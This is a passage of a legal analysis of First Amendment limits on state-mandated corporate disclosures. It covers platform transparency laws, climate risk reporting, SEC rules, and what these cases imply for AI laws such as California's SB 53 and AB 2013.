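Several passages in the *NetChoice* opinion help states that want to require risk reports. In the most important one, Smith responded to a brief from the Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology, which had warned that the trial court's reasoning would endanger impact assessments in other privacy laws, including the California Consumer Privacy Act. Smith called the concern misguided. That act's regulations require businesses that handle the data of at least 10 million consumers a year to report how many people asked to see, correct or delete their information, and how many opted out of having it sold or shared. He described these counts as purely factual and "a far cry" from a duty to judge material detriment to children.

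He also wrote that requiring a company to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" from its services "might not create a problem." He objected to the Design Code because it required companies to measure and disclose the risk that children would see speech the state disfavoured.

This passage is the best text California has for defending SB 53, but it is only a hint. It doesn't identify the acceptable types of risk or explain whether reports on them would be acceptable because they count as commercial speech or because the state could justify them under a stricter test. Smith also made the comparison with the Consumer Privacy Act rather easy by focusing on its tally of deletion requests. The act also calls for regular assessments of the risks that data processing poses to consumers' privacy and security, which are much closer to the Design Code's reports. Smith mentioned these assessments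 but didn't examine what a business would have to say in them.

In footnote 7, the court declined to decide whether a shorter assessment would survive if it covered only the last two questions in the table, on design features and sensitive personal information. Companies could answer these questions fairly factually, since they know whether their videos play automatically and whether they collect children's health data. Although the footnote doesn't approve such an assessment, a state could read it as encouragement to ask companies what their products do without asking whether that is harmful.

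The judges also lifted the block on a rule requiring businesses to explain their privacy terms and policies in language children can understand. That rule always compels speech, but Smith thought that in many cases most of it would be factual and uncontroversial.

### Six categories of speech

AB 587 raised a slightly different problem, because it required companies to report on rules they already had. It named six categories of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference, and the distribution of controlled substances. California added the controlled-substances category after X Corp. sued.

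Twice a year, a large social media company had to tell the attorney general whether its terms of service defined each category, how they defined it, and what policies the company had for dealing with it. The company also had to report statistics on the posts it flagged under these categories, including how many it acted on, how many people saw those posts before it acted, and how often users appealed successfully. It had to break these numbers down further, for example by whether an employee, a user or software had flagged the post. Omitting or misstating something important could cost the company up to $15,000 per violation per day. According to Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, the law required at least 161 separate disclosures even before the state added controlled substances to the categories.

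The trial judge had read the reporting requirement as a duty to describe existing policies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that those policies might themselves be commercial speech, since they are part of the deal between a platform and its users. But it held that a company's "opinions about and reasons for those policies" were different in kind. California had named the categories, so each company had to restate its practices in the state's terms and reveal what it thought about disputed questions, such as whether a campus protest slogan counts as hate speech or a post alleging election fraud is misinformation. The judges thought a company's answers to such questions were sensitive speech with full constitutional protection.

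California stressed that no company had to adopt a policy on any of the categories. A company without a definition of hate speech could report that it had none. Smith dismissed this argument in a footnote, saying that it did not change the nature of what a company had to convey. Reporting no definition would also reveal a position, and the company might be criticized for it.

The distinction between policies and opinions is hard to apply. AB 587 didn't explicitly require companies to explain why they had chosen a definition, and a definition of harassment in the terms of service looks more like a policy than an opinion about one. Yet the court blocked the requirement to report such definitions, while leaving open whether the state could make companies file their complete terms, which might contain the same words. The difference seems to be that California had picked out the controversial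 parts and made companies address each one by name.

The ruling on the statistics shows that even a requirement to report numbers can be blocked. The number of posts a company has removed is a fact that anyone with access to its records can check. But the court blocked these figures along with the definitions because the law sorted them by the same six categories, and the court didn't analyze them separately. A count of deletion requests under the privacy act doesn't depend on a contested idea in this way. This suggests that an AI law would be much safer if it required companies to report how many times a model passed a particular test, rather than how many of its answers were extremist.

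### The managers' politics

Smith thought that usefulness to customers, a common defence of disclosure laws, did not by itself make a disclosure commercial speech. The trial judge had suggested that the reports were commercial partly because they might help people decide whether to use a platform. Smith gave the example of a state that made a social media company disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some users would care, because they might worry that the platform was biased, and a few might leave. He thought it obvious that the users' interest would not make the managers' politics commercial speech.

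The example of managers' politics shows that a disclosure is not commercial just because customers would find it useful. Smith observed that if usefulness were enough, a state could make a business disclose almost anything about itself under a lenient test. But managers' politics have little to do with the product, while a model's tendency to help with cyberattacks is a property of what the customer is buying. California could accept Smith's point about the managers and still argue that a safety result is commercial.

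The state had described AB 587 as only a transparency measure, and Smith asked what it was meant to make transparent. A law that compels non-commercial speech faces strict scrutiny even if its sole aim is openness, so calling an AI law a transparency law does not help defend it in court.

### Two alternatives that the court did not endorse

Smith wrote that the reports would fail strict scrutiny because the state had less intrusive ways to achieve its goal of informing people about how platforms moderate content. He suggested that a company could disclose whether it moderated certain categories of speech without having to define them, or release a sample of the posts it had removed without explaining why.

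In a footnote, the court then declined to say whether either alternative would be constitutional. Goldman, who supported the result, found this odd, since an alternative that may also be illegal is of little use. The complaint is fair. The court's refusal also creates a practical difficulty for legislators, who can adopt its own suggestion and still lose the next case.

Both suggestions do ask for something more concrete than AB 587 did. The second resembles a law that requires an AI developer to publish examples of dangerous requests its model answered, but leaves other people to judge how worrying those examples are.

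The court also did not decide several of X's other arguments, including that AB 587 discriminated between viewpoints and that it interfered with editorial judgment. It did not decide whether the state could require general descriptions of how a platform's automated systems enforce its rules or how it responds to users' complaints. The court distinguished the Fifth and Eleventh Circuit cases because they involved disclosures that did not single out controversial categories.

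### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, California lost because the reports it required were about speech. The Design Code made businesses say which content was harmful to children, and AB 587 made them say what they thought about hate speech and misinformation. Both laws also pressured companies to change what they allowed other people to publish.

Smith objected to the Design Code's reports because they covered the risk of exposure to disfavoured speech, and said that reports on other risks might be different. He wrote that the ruling did not necessarily threaten impact assessments elsewhere. In *X Corp.* he repeatedly noted that the topics were "intensely debated and politically fraught," and used this to explain why the Texas and Florida cases did not help California.

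If this reading is right, SB 53 looks fairly safe from these two precedents, because risks such as the theft of model weights or an attack on a power grid are not disfavoured opinions. A developer could reply that one catastrophic risk does involve content, since a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon by producing expert-level text. But the developer would be assessing its own product's output, not its users' views on a public controversy, and hardly anybody defends instructions for making a nerve agent as a contribution to debate. SB 53 also excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere.

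### The broad reading

The broad reading starts earlier in the court's reasoning, where it decides whether speech is commercial. Smith wrote that the Design Code compelled speech because businesses had to "opine on potential harm to children," and he classified these "subjective opinions" as non-commercial. He said that earning money from a service does not make a company's opinions about it commercial. Under *X Corp.*, speech that does not propose a sale counts as commercial only if it communicates the terms of a transaction.

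A summary of catastrophic risk already fits the *Bolger* factors badly, and it doesn't communicate the terms of a transaction, or at least not in the way a price or a usage limit does. If that makes the summary non-commercial speech, and the state has dictated its subject, strict scrutiny follows almost automatically, whether or not the subject is other people's speech.

Within days of the ruling, Goldman argued in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* that many risk assessments unavoidably require publishers, such as websites, to give opinions about content, so all such mandates may face the same objection. Goldman extended this argument to AI, saying that SB 1047, a California bill built on risk assessments, might not survive. Newsom later vetoed it. If Goldman is right, a good deal of AI regulation is at risk, and even more privacy law. The National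 Law Review counted 20 state consumer privacy laws, 18 of which required impact assessments for some high-risk activities. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Paves the Way for California Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) also predicted more challenges to such laws, despite the court's assurance.

The narrow reading probably fits the *NetChoice* opinion better, because Smith directly addressed other risk reports and declined to condemn them. *X Corp.* is harder to read narrowly. Its topics were political, but its distinction between a policy and a company's reasons for the policy would make sense for any topic. To uphold an AI risk-report requirement under these cases, a judge has to find that the report is mainly about the developer's own product, and that assessing one's own product is different from taking sides in a public dispute.

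### Were these laws really so harmful?

Supporters of the laws thought the court had exaggerated the threat to speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had filed a brief defending the Design Code, described the assessment in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024) as a way to make companies check whether their handling of children's data was steering children towards harmful content. EPIC lawyer Tom McBrien made a similar complaint about *X Corp.* in Gazetteer SF's *X court win guts California’s modest attempt to curb hate speech, disinformation*, calling laws like AB 587 "light-touch" and the slightest of steps in the right direction.

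AB 587 was less burdensome than a law telling platforms what to remove, since it let a company keep any moderation policy or have none. If states can't require companies even to describe their policies, users will have to rely on whatever the companies choose to reveal.

The laws' opponents included groups that usually favour strong privacy rules. EFF, a digital rights organisation, called the end of the impact assessments a victory for internet users of all ages, although it had also argued that the act's privacy protections could survive separately under a more lenient test. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press supported X because a ruling for California would have endangered news organisations' editorial independence. This worry is serious because a state that can make a social network report twice a year on how it defines misinformation could probably require the same of a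 newspaper, and the newspaper might well change its coverage before the next report.

Goldman treated that worry as the central issue and criticised Smith for not doing so. Goldman pointed out that all corporate disclosures can affect what customers buy, so another court could easily reject the claim that the reports were non-commercial. Goldman thought the better objection was that California had imposed the reports on publishers, and that having to answer the state's questions would distort their editorial choices.

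If Goldman has identified the real harm, the case for protecting an AI developer's risk assessment becomes weaker, because estimating the chance that a model will escape its developer's control is much closer to engineering than to editing. Goldman also suggests that risk assessments amount to censorship of AI, but that claim would need further support, presumably an argument that a model's answers are the developer's speech and that assessments would pressure the developer to restrict them. That argument might work for assessments of political bias or misinformation, but it seems much less plausible for assessments of cyberattack risk.

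### The end of the AB 587 case

California gave up the contested reporting requirements in a settlement filed in February 2025. According to Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, the state agreed that the provisions tied to the six categories violated the First Amendment, both on their face and as applied to X. The state also paid $345,576 towards X's legal costs, and X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law. The trial court entered final judgment in March 2025 and permanently enjoined the abandoned provisions, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Xed Out*.

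Large platforms must still post their terms of service, file them with the state, and describe their moderation practices in general terms. A spokesperson for the attorney general told Courthouse News that the state would enforce these remaining requirements. Goldman doubted that anyone would benefit, because compliance teams would write vague descriptions to avoid trouble. Goldman thought the requirement to describe moderation practices was unconstitutional too. Because the case settled, no court has decided that question and no higher court has reviewed Smith's reasoning, which still binds federal trial judges in California.

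### The Design Code returns in 2026

The Design Code case is still going. After the 2024 ruling, the trial judge blocked the entire act a second time, and California appealed again to the same three judges. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), Smith reversed most of that order on 12 March. The appeal did not cover the impact assessment, which remains blocked.

This time NetChoice argued that the act's definition of covered businesses depended on content and that this flaw carried over to the rest of the act. The judges held that NetChoice had not shown what the definition covered in practice. The definition includes six indicators and reaches many kinds of business, some of which publish nothing expressive. In 2024 NetChoice had won its facial challenge to the impact assessment without such evidence because every covered business had to answer the same questions. An AI developer challenging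 a single uniform reporting duty would be in the same position as NetChoice in 2024.

The court kept the act's limits on the use of children's data and its ban on manipulative design blocked because they were too vague. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) attributes the vagueness to phrases such as "materially detrimental," "well-being" and "best interests of children." California said it had taken "best interests of children" from family law, but a judge in a family case considers one child at a time, while a company would have to predict what is best for children in general.

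Vagueness is a separate constitutional problem from compelled speech, but a badly drafted risk law could easily have both. SB 53 is more precise than the Design Code because it sets thresholds in casualties and dollars, though the meaning of its term "material" is still open to argument.

NetChoice described the ruling as a major victory, while EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) called it the court's third rebuke of NetChoice's methods. EPIC's description better fits the part of the ruling on facial challenges, but NetChoice kept the part of its 2024 victory that is most relevant to disclosure laws.

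### New York reaches the opposite result

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act is very similar to AB 587. It requires social media companies to report to the state's attorney general their policies on hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. X sued in June 2025. According to Justia's *X Alleges New York’s “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech*, the complaint called the reporting rules a "carbon copy" of California's and said the legislature had refused to discuss changes after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. The law's sponsors, Brad Hoylman-Sigal and Grace Lee, told Fortune (2025) that X was using the First Amendment as a shield against accountability.

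Judge John Cronan, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, dismissed the suit on 26 August 2026 (Stempel 2026, Reuters). Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies* explains that Cronan treated the reports as commercial speech because a platform's moderation rules are closely connected to the terms on which it deals with its users. The controversial nature of a subject did not change that. Cronan said the answer would be different if New York had also required the company to give its reasons for the rules.

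Cronan and Smith thus distinguished a policy from the reasons for it in much the same way, but classified very similar reports differently. Smith thought that asking a company how it defines hate speech makes it reveal an opinion, while Cronan thought it makes the company describe its service. Cronan's view fits better with the idea that customers should know the rules before they sign up, but Smith's takes better account of why a state would choose those particular categories.

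A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and X can appeal to the Second Circuit. That court has been cautious about a related New York law, which requires social networks to have a policy for handling complaints about hateful conduct. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the judges asked New York's highest court to interpret the law before they ruled on it. *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading* (Mann and Polster, 2026) reports that the law would probably be constitutional under one interpretation but not the other, and that a divided state court chose the one likely to save it.

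New York's RAISE Act would benefit from Cronan's approach, but not in every respect. A developer's safety framework is a policy, and its customers arguably rely on it much as a platform's users rely on its moderation rules. But the act, like SB 53, also requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish a justification. Cronan suggested that a demand for reasons would be different, even under his more lenient view. To reduce the legal risk, a legislature could require only the old text, the new text and the date of the change, and let the company decide whether to explain it.

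## Can a company be made to publish predictions about its own risks?

In the Ninth Circuit, the government probably cannot make a company publish predictions about its own risks, at least when the subject is politically contested. The court held in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (9 November 2026) that California likely cannot make large companies publish reports on how climate change threatens their finances. Until then, lawyers could read the 2024 platform rulings as protecting companies only from having to judge other people's speech. That reading is now much harder to defend, because the climate reports concerned each company's own business.

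The same decision let California keep requiring companies to publish their own greenhouse gas emissions, which suggests that a state may require companies to disclose measurements but not predictions. But emissions figures also rest on estimates, and federal securities law has required public companies to describe their risks for decades.

### What the climate laws required

Governor Newsom signed SB 253 and SB 261 on 7 October 2023. SB 253 applies to US companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, while SB 261 sets the threshold at $500 million. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

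SB 253 requires companies to report their emissions every year, in three groups that accountants call scopes:

- Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as the gas a bakery burns in its ovens.
- Scope 2 covers the production of the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys.
- Scope 3 covers everything else in the company's value chain, such as the farms that grow the bakery's wheat.

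Reports on Scopes 1 and 2 first fell due on 10 November 2026, and Scope 3 was to follow in 2027.

SB 261 required companies to publish a report on their websites every two years that evaluated their climate-related risks and described what they were doing about them, according to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025). The law pointed companies to a framework from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international group of financial and business experts. That framework covers physical dangers such as floods, as well as losses from new laws, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Companies following it also describe how their strategies would hold up under different amounts of warming. A company that did not comply with SB 261 faced penalties of up to $50,000 a year, according to Gibson Dunn, the challengers' law firm.

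The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and several other trade groups sued in January 2024. They said the laws made companies voice the state's preferred views on climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), they also argued that investors' "curiosity" did not justify compelling speech. Judge Kavanaugh had given a similar warning in the meat-label case.

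In August 2025, the trial judge, Otis Wright, found that both laws regulated commercial speech and refused to block either. Courthouse News quoted him as writing that SB 253 did not make companies say they were "responsible" for their emissions or support any climate policy. The challengers appealed, and in November they also asked the U.S. Supreme Court for an emergency order. They withdrew that request after the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 in a brief order that gave no reasons. Companies waited almost a year to learn why the court had treated the two laws differently.

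The court then reached these results:

| Duty | Kind of speech | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions (SB 253) | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Likely constitutional |
| Scope 3 emissions (SB 253) | Non-commercial | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
| Climate-risk report (SB 261) | Non-commercial | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |

### A company's own emissions

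Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they give facts about a company's own operations and bear on what the opinion called "capital transactions," such as investing. In her view, the figures work rather like product warnings for investors, since high emissions may signal lower returns. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), she also stressed that no company had to accept blame, attach moral significance to its emissions or endorse the state's policies.

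This view of commercial speech is broader than the one in *X Corp.*, where the court looked for speech that communicates the terms of a transaction. A factory's emissions help a buyer decide what a company's shares are worth, but they are not a term of the sale. A judge could apply similar reasoning to many other facts that companies would rather keep private.

Nguyen applied intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether the more lenient Zauderer test was available. Because the emissions rules passed the stricter test, the court did not need to revisit whether Zauderer covers only misleading advertising, as she had concluded in the San Francisco soda case.

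The judges accepted two of California's three reasons for the law. They agreed that the state had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate data and in reducing emissions, and they credited studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7 to 8 percent under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. They rejected the third reason, that the law was needed to stop companies misleading the public about their climate record. According to Morrison Foerster, the evidence did not show that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people. The court also did not think it inherently misleading for a company to lobby against climate laws while using green branding.

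So a state can win without proving deception or relying on the Zauderer test if it has good evidence that disclosure works. That is probably the most useful part of the ruling for legislators. But California could cite studies because other governments had already required emissions reports. The first state to require a new kind of report won't have such studies.

The challengers also argued that California should have covered only public companies, or estimated the emissions itself. The majority, which included Kiyo Matsumoto, a trial judge visiting from Brooklyn, disagreed. Judge Mark Bennett, who had sat on the panel in both 2024 platform cases, dissented from this part of the ruling and would have blocked both laws entirely (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

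### Emissions from suppliers and customers

The court held that Scope 3 figures, though also numbers, were not commercial speech because they describe what third parties do across the value chain. It considered those activities too loosely connected to the company's own operations and to decisions about investing in the company.

Strict scrutiny then applied. A company can try to collect emissions figures from its suppliers and contractors, or it can fill the gaps with industry averages, but the judges thought neither method accurate enough to justify compelling companies to publish the results. Voluntary reporting or estimates by the state would burden speech less. California had also submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

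There is a fair explanation for why the court treated state estimates differently for Scope 3 than for Scope 1 and 2, where it rejected them as a substitute for company reports. A company knows how much fuel it burned, so its own figure would be better than an official's estimate, but it often has no such advantage when the emissions come from a supplier's supplier. Intermediate scrutiny also doesn't require a state to choose the least restrictive option.

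The reasoning about third parties is less convincing for some products. Most of the emissions connected with a petrol car come from driving it, and SB 253 would count those in the carmaker's Scope 3 total. The driver is a third party, but fuel consumption is a feature of the car, and federal law already requires a fuel economy label on new cars. The same difficulty could arise for any product whose dangers depend on how people use it, including an AI model.

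### Why a forecast of climate risk was different

All three judges agreed that SB 261 was likely unconstitutional. The court contrasted the reports the law required with figures for past emissions. According to Morrison Foerster, the judges objected that companies had to predict uncertain matters such as future legislation, litigation and damage to their reputations. Companies also had to make normative assessments by saying how climate change should influence their business models and plans. The court described the resulting statements as "value-laden" and the subject as "politically fraught," a phrase it had also used in *X Corp.* It treated the reporting requirement as compelling companies to give subjective views within a framework the state prescribed.

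The problem with this reasoning is that SB 261 asked about financial risk. The court had just held that emissions figures are commercial speech because they may signal a financial risk to investors. A report describing the risk itself seems even closer to an investor's decision, yet the court held that it was not commercial speech. Nguyen answered that such a report goes beyond economic information tied to a transaction. That answer is persuasive when the question is how a company should change its strategy in response to climate change, but much less so when the question is whether a warehouse is likely to flood.

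The opinion's objections to prediction, value judgments, the political subject and the state's framework are easy to separate in theory. Suppose a law required ski resorts to tell season-ticket buyers how many days of snow they expected. The resorts would have to predict, but hardly anyone would call their answers ideological, and the answers would be directly relevant to a sale. Because SB 261 had all the objectionable features at once, the ruling doesn't establish that prediction alone would make a disclosure law fail, and a state defending SB 53 would want to point this out.

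California's reporting requirement also failed the tailoring test. The court said the state could have encouraged companies to disclose risks voluntarily or passed existing disclosures on to the public. It could also have reduced emissions by regulating them directly.

Incentives for voluntary reports might work well for companies with good news but badly for the rest, which investors most need to hear from. Regulating emissions directly would not inform investors, and most companies would find it far more burdensome than writing a report. It counts as a less restrictive alternative only because the First Amendment protects speech, not carbon dioxide emissions.

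### What is still undecided

The ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction, so the case now returns to the trial court. Daryl Joseffer, president of the Chamber's litigation centre, called the decision an important victory and said the Chamber would seek permanent injunctions. Ceres, a nonprofit that filed a brief for the state, reaffirmed its support for the laws.

Judge Wright must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 provision, which WilmerHale calls the most consequential open question in the case. If it can't, California could lose the emissions reporting requirements that survived the appeal. One unconstitutional requirement can endanger the lawful ones around it when a legislature has not made clear that they should stand alone.

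Either side could ask a larger panel to rehear the appeal, generally by about 23 November. The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* listed no petition as of 18 November. The Dispute Index, updated on the 23rd, still described rehearing only as a possibility.

### How much judgment is in a measurement?

Lawyers commenting on the case before the ruling correctly expected it to depend on this distinction. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* describes the judges in January 2026 testing the difference between standardised data and narrative that depends on judgment. An earlier note, FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*, puts SB 253 on the factual side because it covers "measured or calculated" emissions, and so treats calculated figures as factual too.

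Few companies measure their emissions directly. Large power stations often have monitors in their chimneys, but most businesses estimate theirs by multiplying the fuel they burned by a standard factor. Burning a gallon of diesel releases about 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a haulage company that used a million gallons would report roughly 10,000 tonnes.

Emissions from diesel are easy to calculate, but a gas company has to estimate how much methane leaks from its pipes and then convert it into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane warms the planet nearly 30 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 100 years, and more than 80 times as much over 20 years. Reporting standards normally use the 100-year figure. That is a sensible convention, but it involves a judgment about how much the next two decades matter compared with the eight after them. A company can also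 calculate two quite different totals for its electricity emissions, depending on whether it uses the local grid's average or counts the renewable power it has contracted to buy.

Scope 1 and 2 emissions figures contain estimates and even some value judgments, but they are still factual because the reporting standard settles most of the contestable choices in advance. An auditor with the fuel receipts and the agreed emission factors should reach about the same total as the company, and nobody would take that total as the company's opinion.

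A state framework can help a disclosure law withstand a compelled-speech challenge if it prescribes a method, which takes opinion out of the answer. A list of open questions, which is mostly what SB 261 prescribed, can weaken the law because each company has to give its own opinion on a subject the state has chosen.

If that is right, the difference between the past and the future matters less than the opinion makes it seem. For example, a law could require a company to count its warehouses in areas where the federal flood map shows at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. Although the map is a prediction, the count would be a fact about the company that anyone with its list of addresses could check. A legislature could turn some other predictions into facts in the same way, by having an outside body make the predictions.

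A state can rely on an outside body's judgment and still lose, as California did in the glyphosate case. A law based on flood maps would be easier to defend, because few people dispute the maps in general and the company could say where it thought they were wrong. For a danger without an accepted map, the state would have to choose whose forecast to use, and a company could argue that the choice was itself controversial.

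### Public companies already publish predictions

Companies that sell securities to the US public have to do much of what SB 261 demanded. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, requires most of them to describe the material factors that make investing in them risky. They must also discuss known trends and uncertainties reasonably likely to affect their results.

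A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how probable it is and how large its effect would be. A company therefore has to forecast such events before it can decide what to disclose.

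Larger public companies must publish quantitative information about market risks, such as how much they could lose if interest rates or exchange rates moved. One method the SEC permits is value at risk, which estimates the loss that a company will not exceed, with a stated probability. Accounting rules also require banks to estimate how much borrowers will never repay over the life of their loans, and to deduct that amount from the value of the loans.

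In 2010 the SEC issued guidance explaining that its existing rules could require a company to disclose how climate change affects it, including through legislation, physical damage and shifts in demand. According to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261*, California said at the hearing in *Sanchez* that the information in SB 261 reports was "quite similar" to disclosures companies already had to make, but that the law went further. The comparison helped answer critics who called the law novel, but it risked making the law look less necessary.

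### Why securities disclosure has been safe

Courts have mostly assumed that these rules are constitutional. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), a case about a lawyer who solicited accident victims in person, the U.S. Supreme Court listed the exchange of information about securities among the kinds of communication that governments regulate without offending the First Amendment, but it did not explain why. The D.C. Circuit came closer to giving a reason in *SEC v. Wall Street Publishing Institute* (1988), which concerned a magazine that ran flattering articles about companies. The court held that the First Amendment allowed the SEC to make the magazine disclose payment for such articles, because the government's power over speech about buying and selling securities is at least as broad as its power over commercial speech generally.

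The usual justification is that a prospectus is part of an offer to sell something, and the seller knows far more than the buyer about what is being sold. A company can also avoid many of the duties by not selling securities to the public. The law professor Georgiev adds that US markets' well-known transparency has long been a product of the SEC's disclosure system, which suggests that both investors and companies have come to depend on that system.

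This justification fits SB 261 poorly, because the law applied to private companies that offered no investments to the public. But SB 253 also covers private companies, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat that as a flaw, so the lack of a public offering can't fully explain why the court treated the two laws differently.

Another difference is that securities law handles predictions carefully. Until the 1970s the SEC generally kept earnings projections out of company filings because it feared that investors would trust them too much. It later encouraged but did not require companies to publish forecasts, and it distinguished forecasts from trends that managers already knew about. In 1995 Congress protected many forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the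 Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a company's registration statement is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion.

A company has to describe its risks, but it chooses the words and seldom has to give probabilities. As a result, many risk sections are long and generic. The SEC has tried for years to discourage boilerplate, without much success.

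Neutrality is probably the best reason to expect the general risk rules to survive a challenge based on *Sanchez*. The SEC asks companies what could hurt investors and lets each one decide whether that is a lawsuit, a drought or a new competitor, while SB 261 chose the subject for all of them. But choosing the subject can't be enough to invalidate a rule. Since 2023 the SEC has required public companies to describe material risks from cybersecurity threats, and few people would call that requirement ideological. The political controversy over climate change seems to have strongly influenced the result in *Sanchez*, which makes the constitutionality of requiring a risk report depend partly on how controversial its subject is at the time.

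### Minerals from Congo

A disclosure requirement can fail a compelled-speech challenge even if the disclosure is part of a securities filing. In 2010 Congress ordered the SEC to write rules for companies whose products need tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold, because armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were financing themselves by trading these minerals. A company that might be using minerals from Congo or its neighbours had to investigate where they came from. Unless it could show that the minerals had not financed armed groups, it had to report to the SEC, and state on its own website, that the products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'"

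The National Association of Manufacturers objected to that last statement but raised no First Amendment objection to the rest of the report. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the association in 2014 and again in August 2015, after the meat-label case had changed the law. Judge Randolph wrote both opinions. In 2015 he confined the Zauderer test to advertising and labelling at the point of sale, so it did not cover a report to investors. He added that the rule would fail the test anyway, because the government had only speculated that the disclosure would reduce violence. He also found that the phrase was not purely factual and uncontroversial, because it made a company tell consumers that its products were "ethically tainted" even if they had only indirectly financed an armed group.

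Judge Srinivasan dissented. He pointed out that companies make all kinds of disclosures to investors, and nobody thinks ordinary ones raise a serious First Amendment problem. He argued that if the SEC could make a company name the country its minerals came from, it should also be able to make the company use a defined phrase to say whether those minerals had financed armed groups. The company could add its own explanation of the phrase.

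Srinivasan was right that the statute defined the phrase precisely, but Randolph had the stronger argument about how people would understand it, because most readers of a company's website won't look up a statutory definition. The case also shows why Nguyen specified that emissions reports involve no admission of guilt. A disclosure about what happened in a supply chain can be struck down because its wording implies a moral judgment, even if it contains no prediction.

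In its 2014 opinion, the court suggested that companies might describe their products in their own words, or that the government could compile its own list from information companies filed. SB 261 mostly let companies choose their wording, and it still failed. Letting companies choose their words can keep them from having to use a loaded phrase, but they must still express a view.

### Reasons for buying back shares

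The Fifth Circuit was much more permissive of compelled explanations in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023). Companies sometimes buy back their own shares, which can raise the share price, and critics suspect that some executives use buybacks to meet their bonus targets. The SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to report each day's purchases and explain why they made them.

The Chamber argued that requiring companies to give reasons for their buybacks compelled them to state opinions. The court applied the Zauderer test and disagreed. It found that a company's reason for a buyback was a fact about its own decision, and that stating it did not require the company to take a side in the political argument over whether buybacks are good for the economy.

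The Fifth Circuit's approach is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's view in *X Corp.* that a company's reasons for its policies are different in kind from the policies. But it has some support in *Omnicare*, where the Supreme Court observed that anyone who states a belief also affirms the fact that they hold it. A state could use that to defend a required risk estimate by arguing that the company only has to report what it already believes.

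Taken that far, the argument would turn every compelled opinion into a compelled fact and erase the distinction in *Zauderer*. A narrower version works better. A company that has bought back shares presumably had a reason, and its board minutes may record it, so an investigator can check the reason the company gives. The same is true of a forecast that managers wrote down and relied on, but not of one that the company makes only because the law requires it. SB 261 would have required many companies to make forecasts of the second kind.

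Although the SEC won on the speech claim, the court found that the agency had not responded properly to comments or adequately weighed the rule's costs and benefits. The court gave the SEC 30 days to fix these problems. The SEC missed the deadline, and the court struck down the whole rule in December 2023.

Until recently, lawsuits over the SEC's climate disclosure rule were heading toward a decision that would have been a better test of securities law and climate risk. The rule, adopted on 6 March 2024, would have required public companies to report material climate risks. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* recounts that the SEC suspended it within a month while the lawsuits went ahead in the Eighth Circuit, and that the agency's acting chairman called it "deeply flawed" in February 2025. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that the SEC now plans to withdraw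 it. No appeals court has ruled on whether the First Amendment allows the SEC to require public companies to publish the kind of climate forecast that California could not require under SB 261.

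## Does a law on disclosing AI training data violate the First Amendment?

Such a law probably does not violate the First Amendment, according to the only court to have ruled so far. On 4 March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused to block AB 2013, a state law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, had sued to stop the law and has since appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

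California should find it easier to defend a disclosure law about training data than one about climate risk. AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose what they have already done, not to make predictions. If the Ninth Circuit decides that California can't require even that, SB 53's risk summaries will be very hard to defend. A win for California would do less to protect the summaries, since the court might uphold AB 2013 only because it requires facts.

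### Twelve topics

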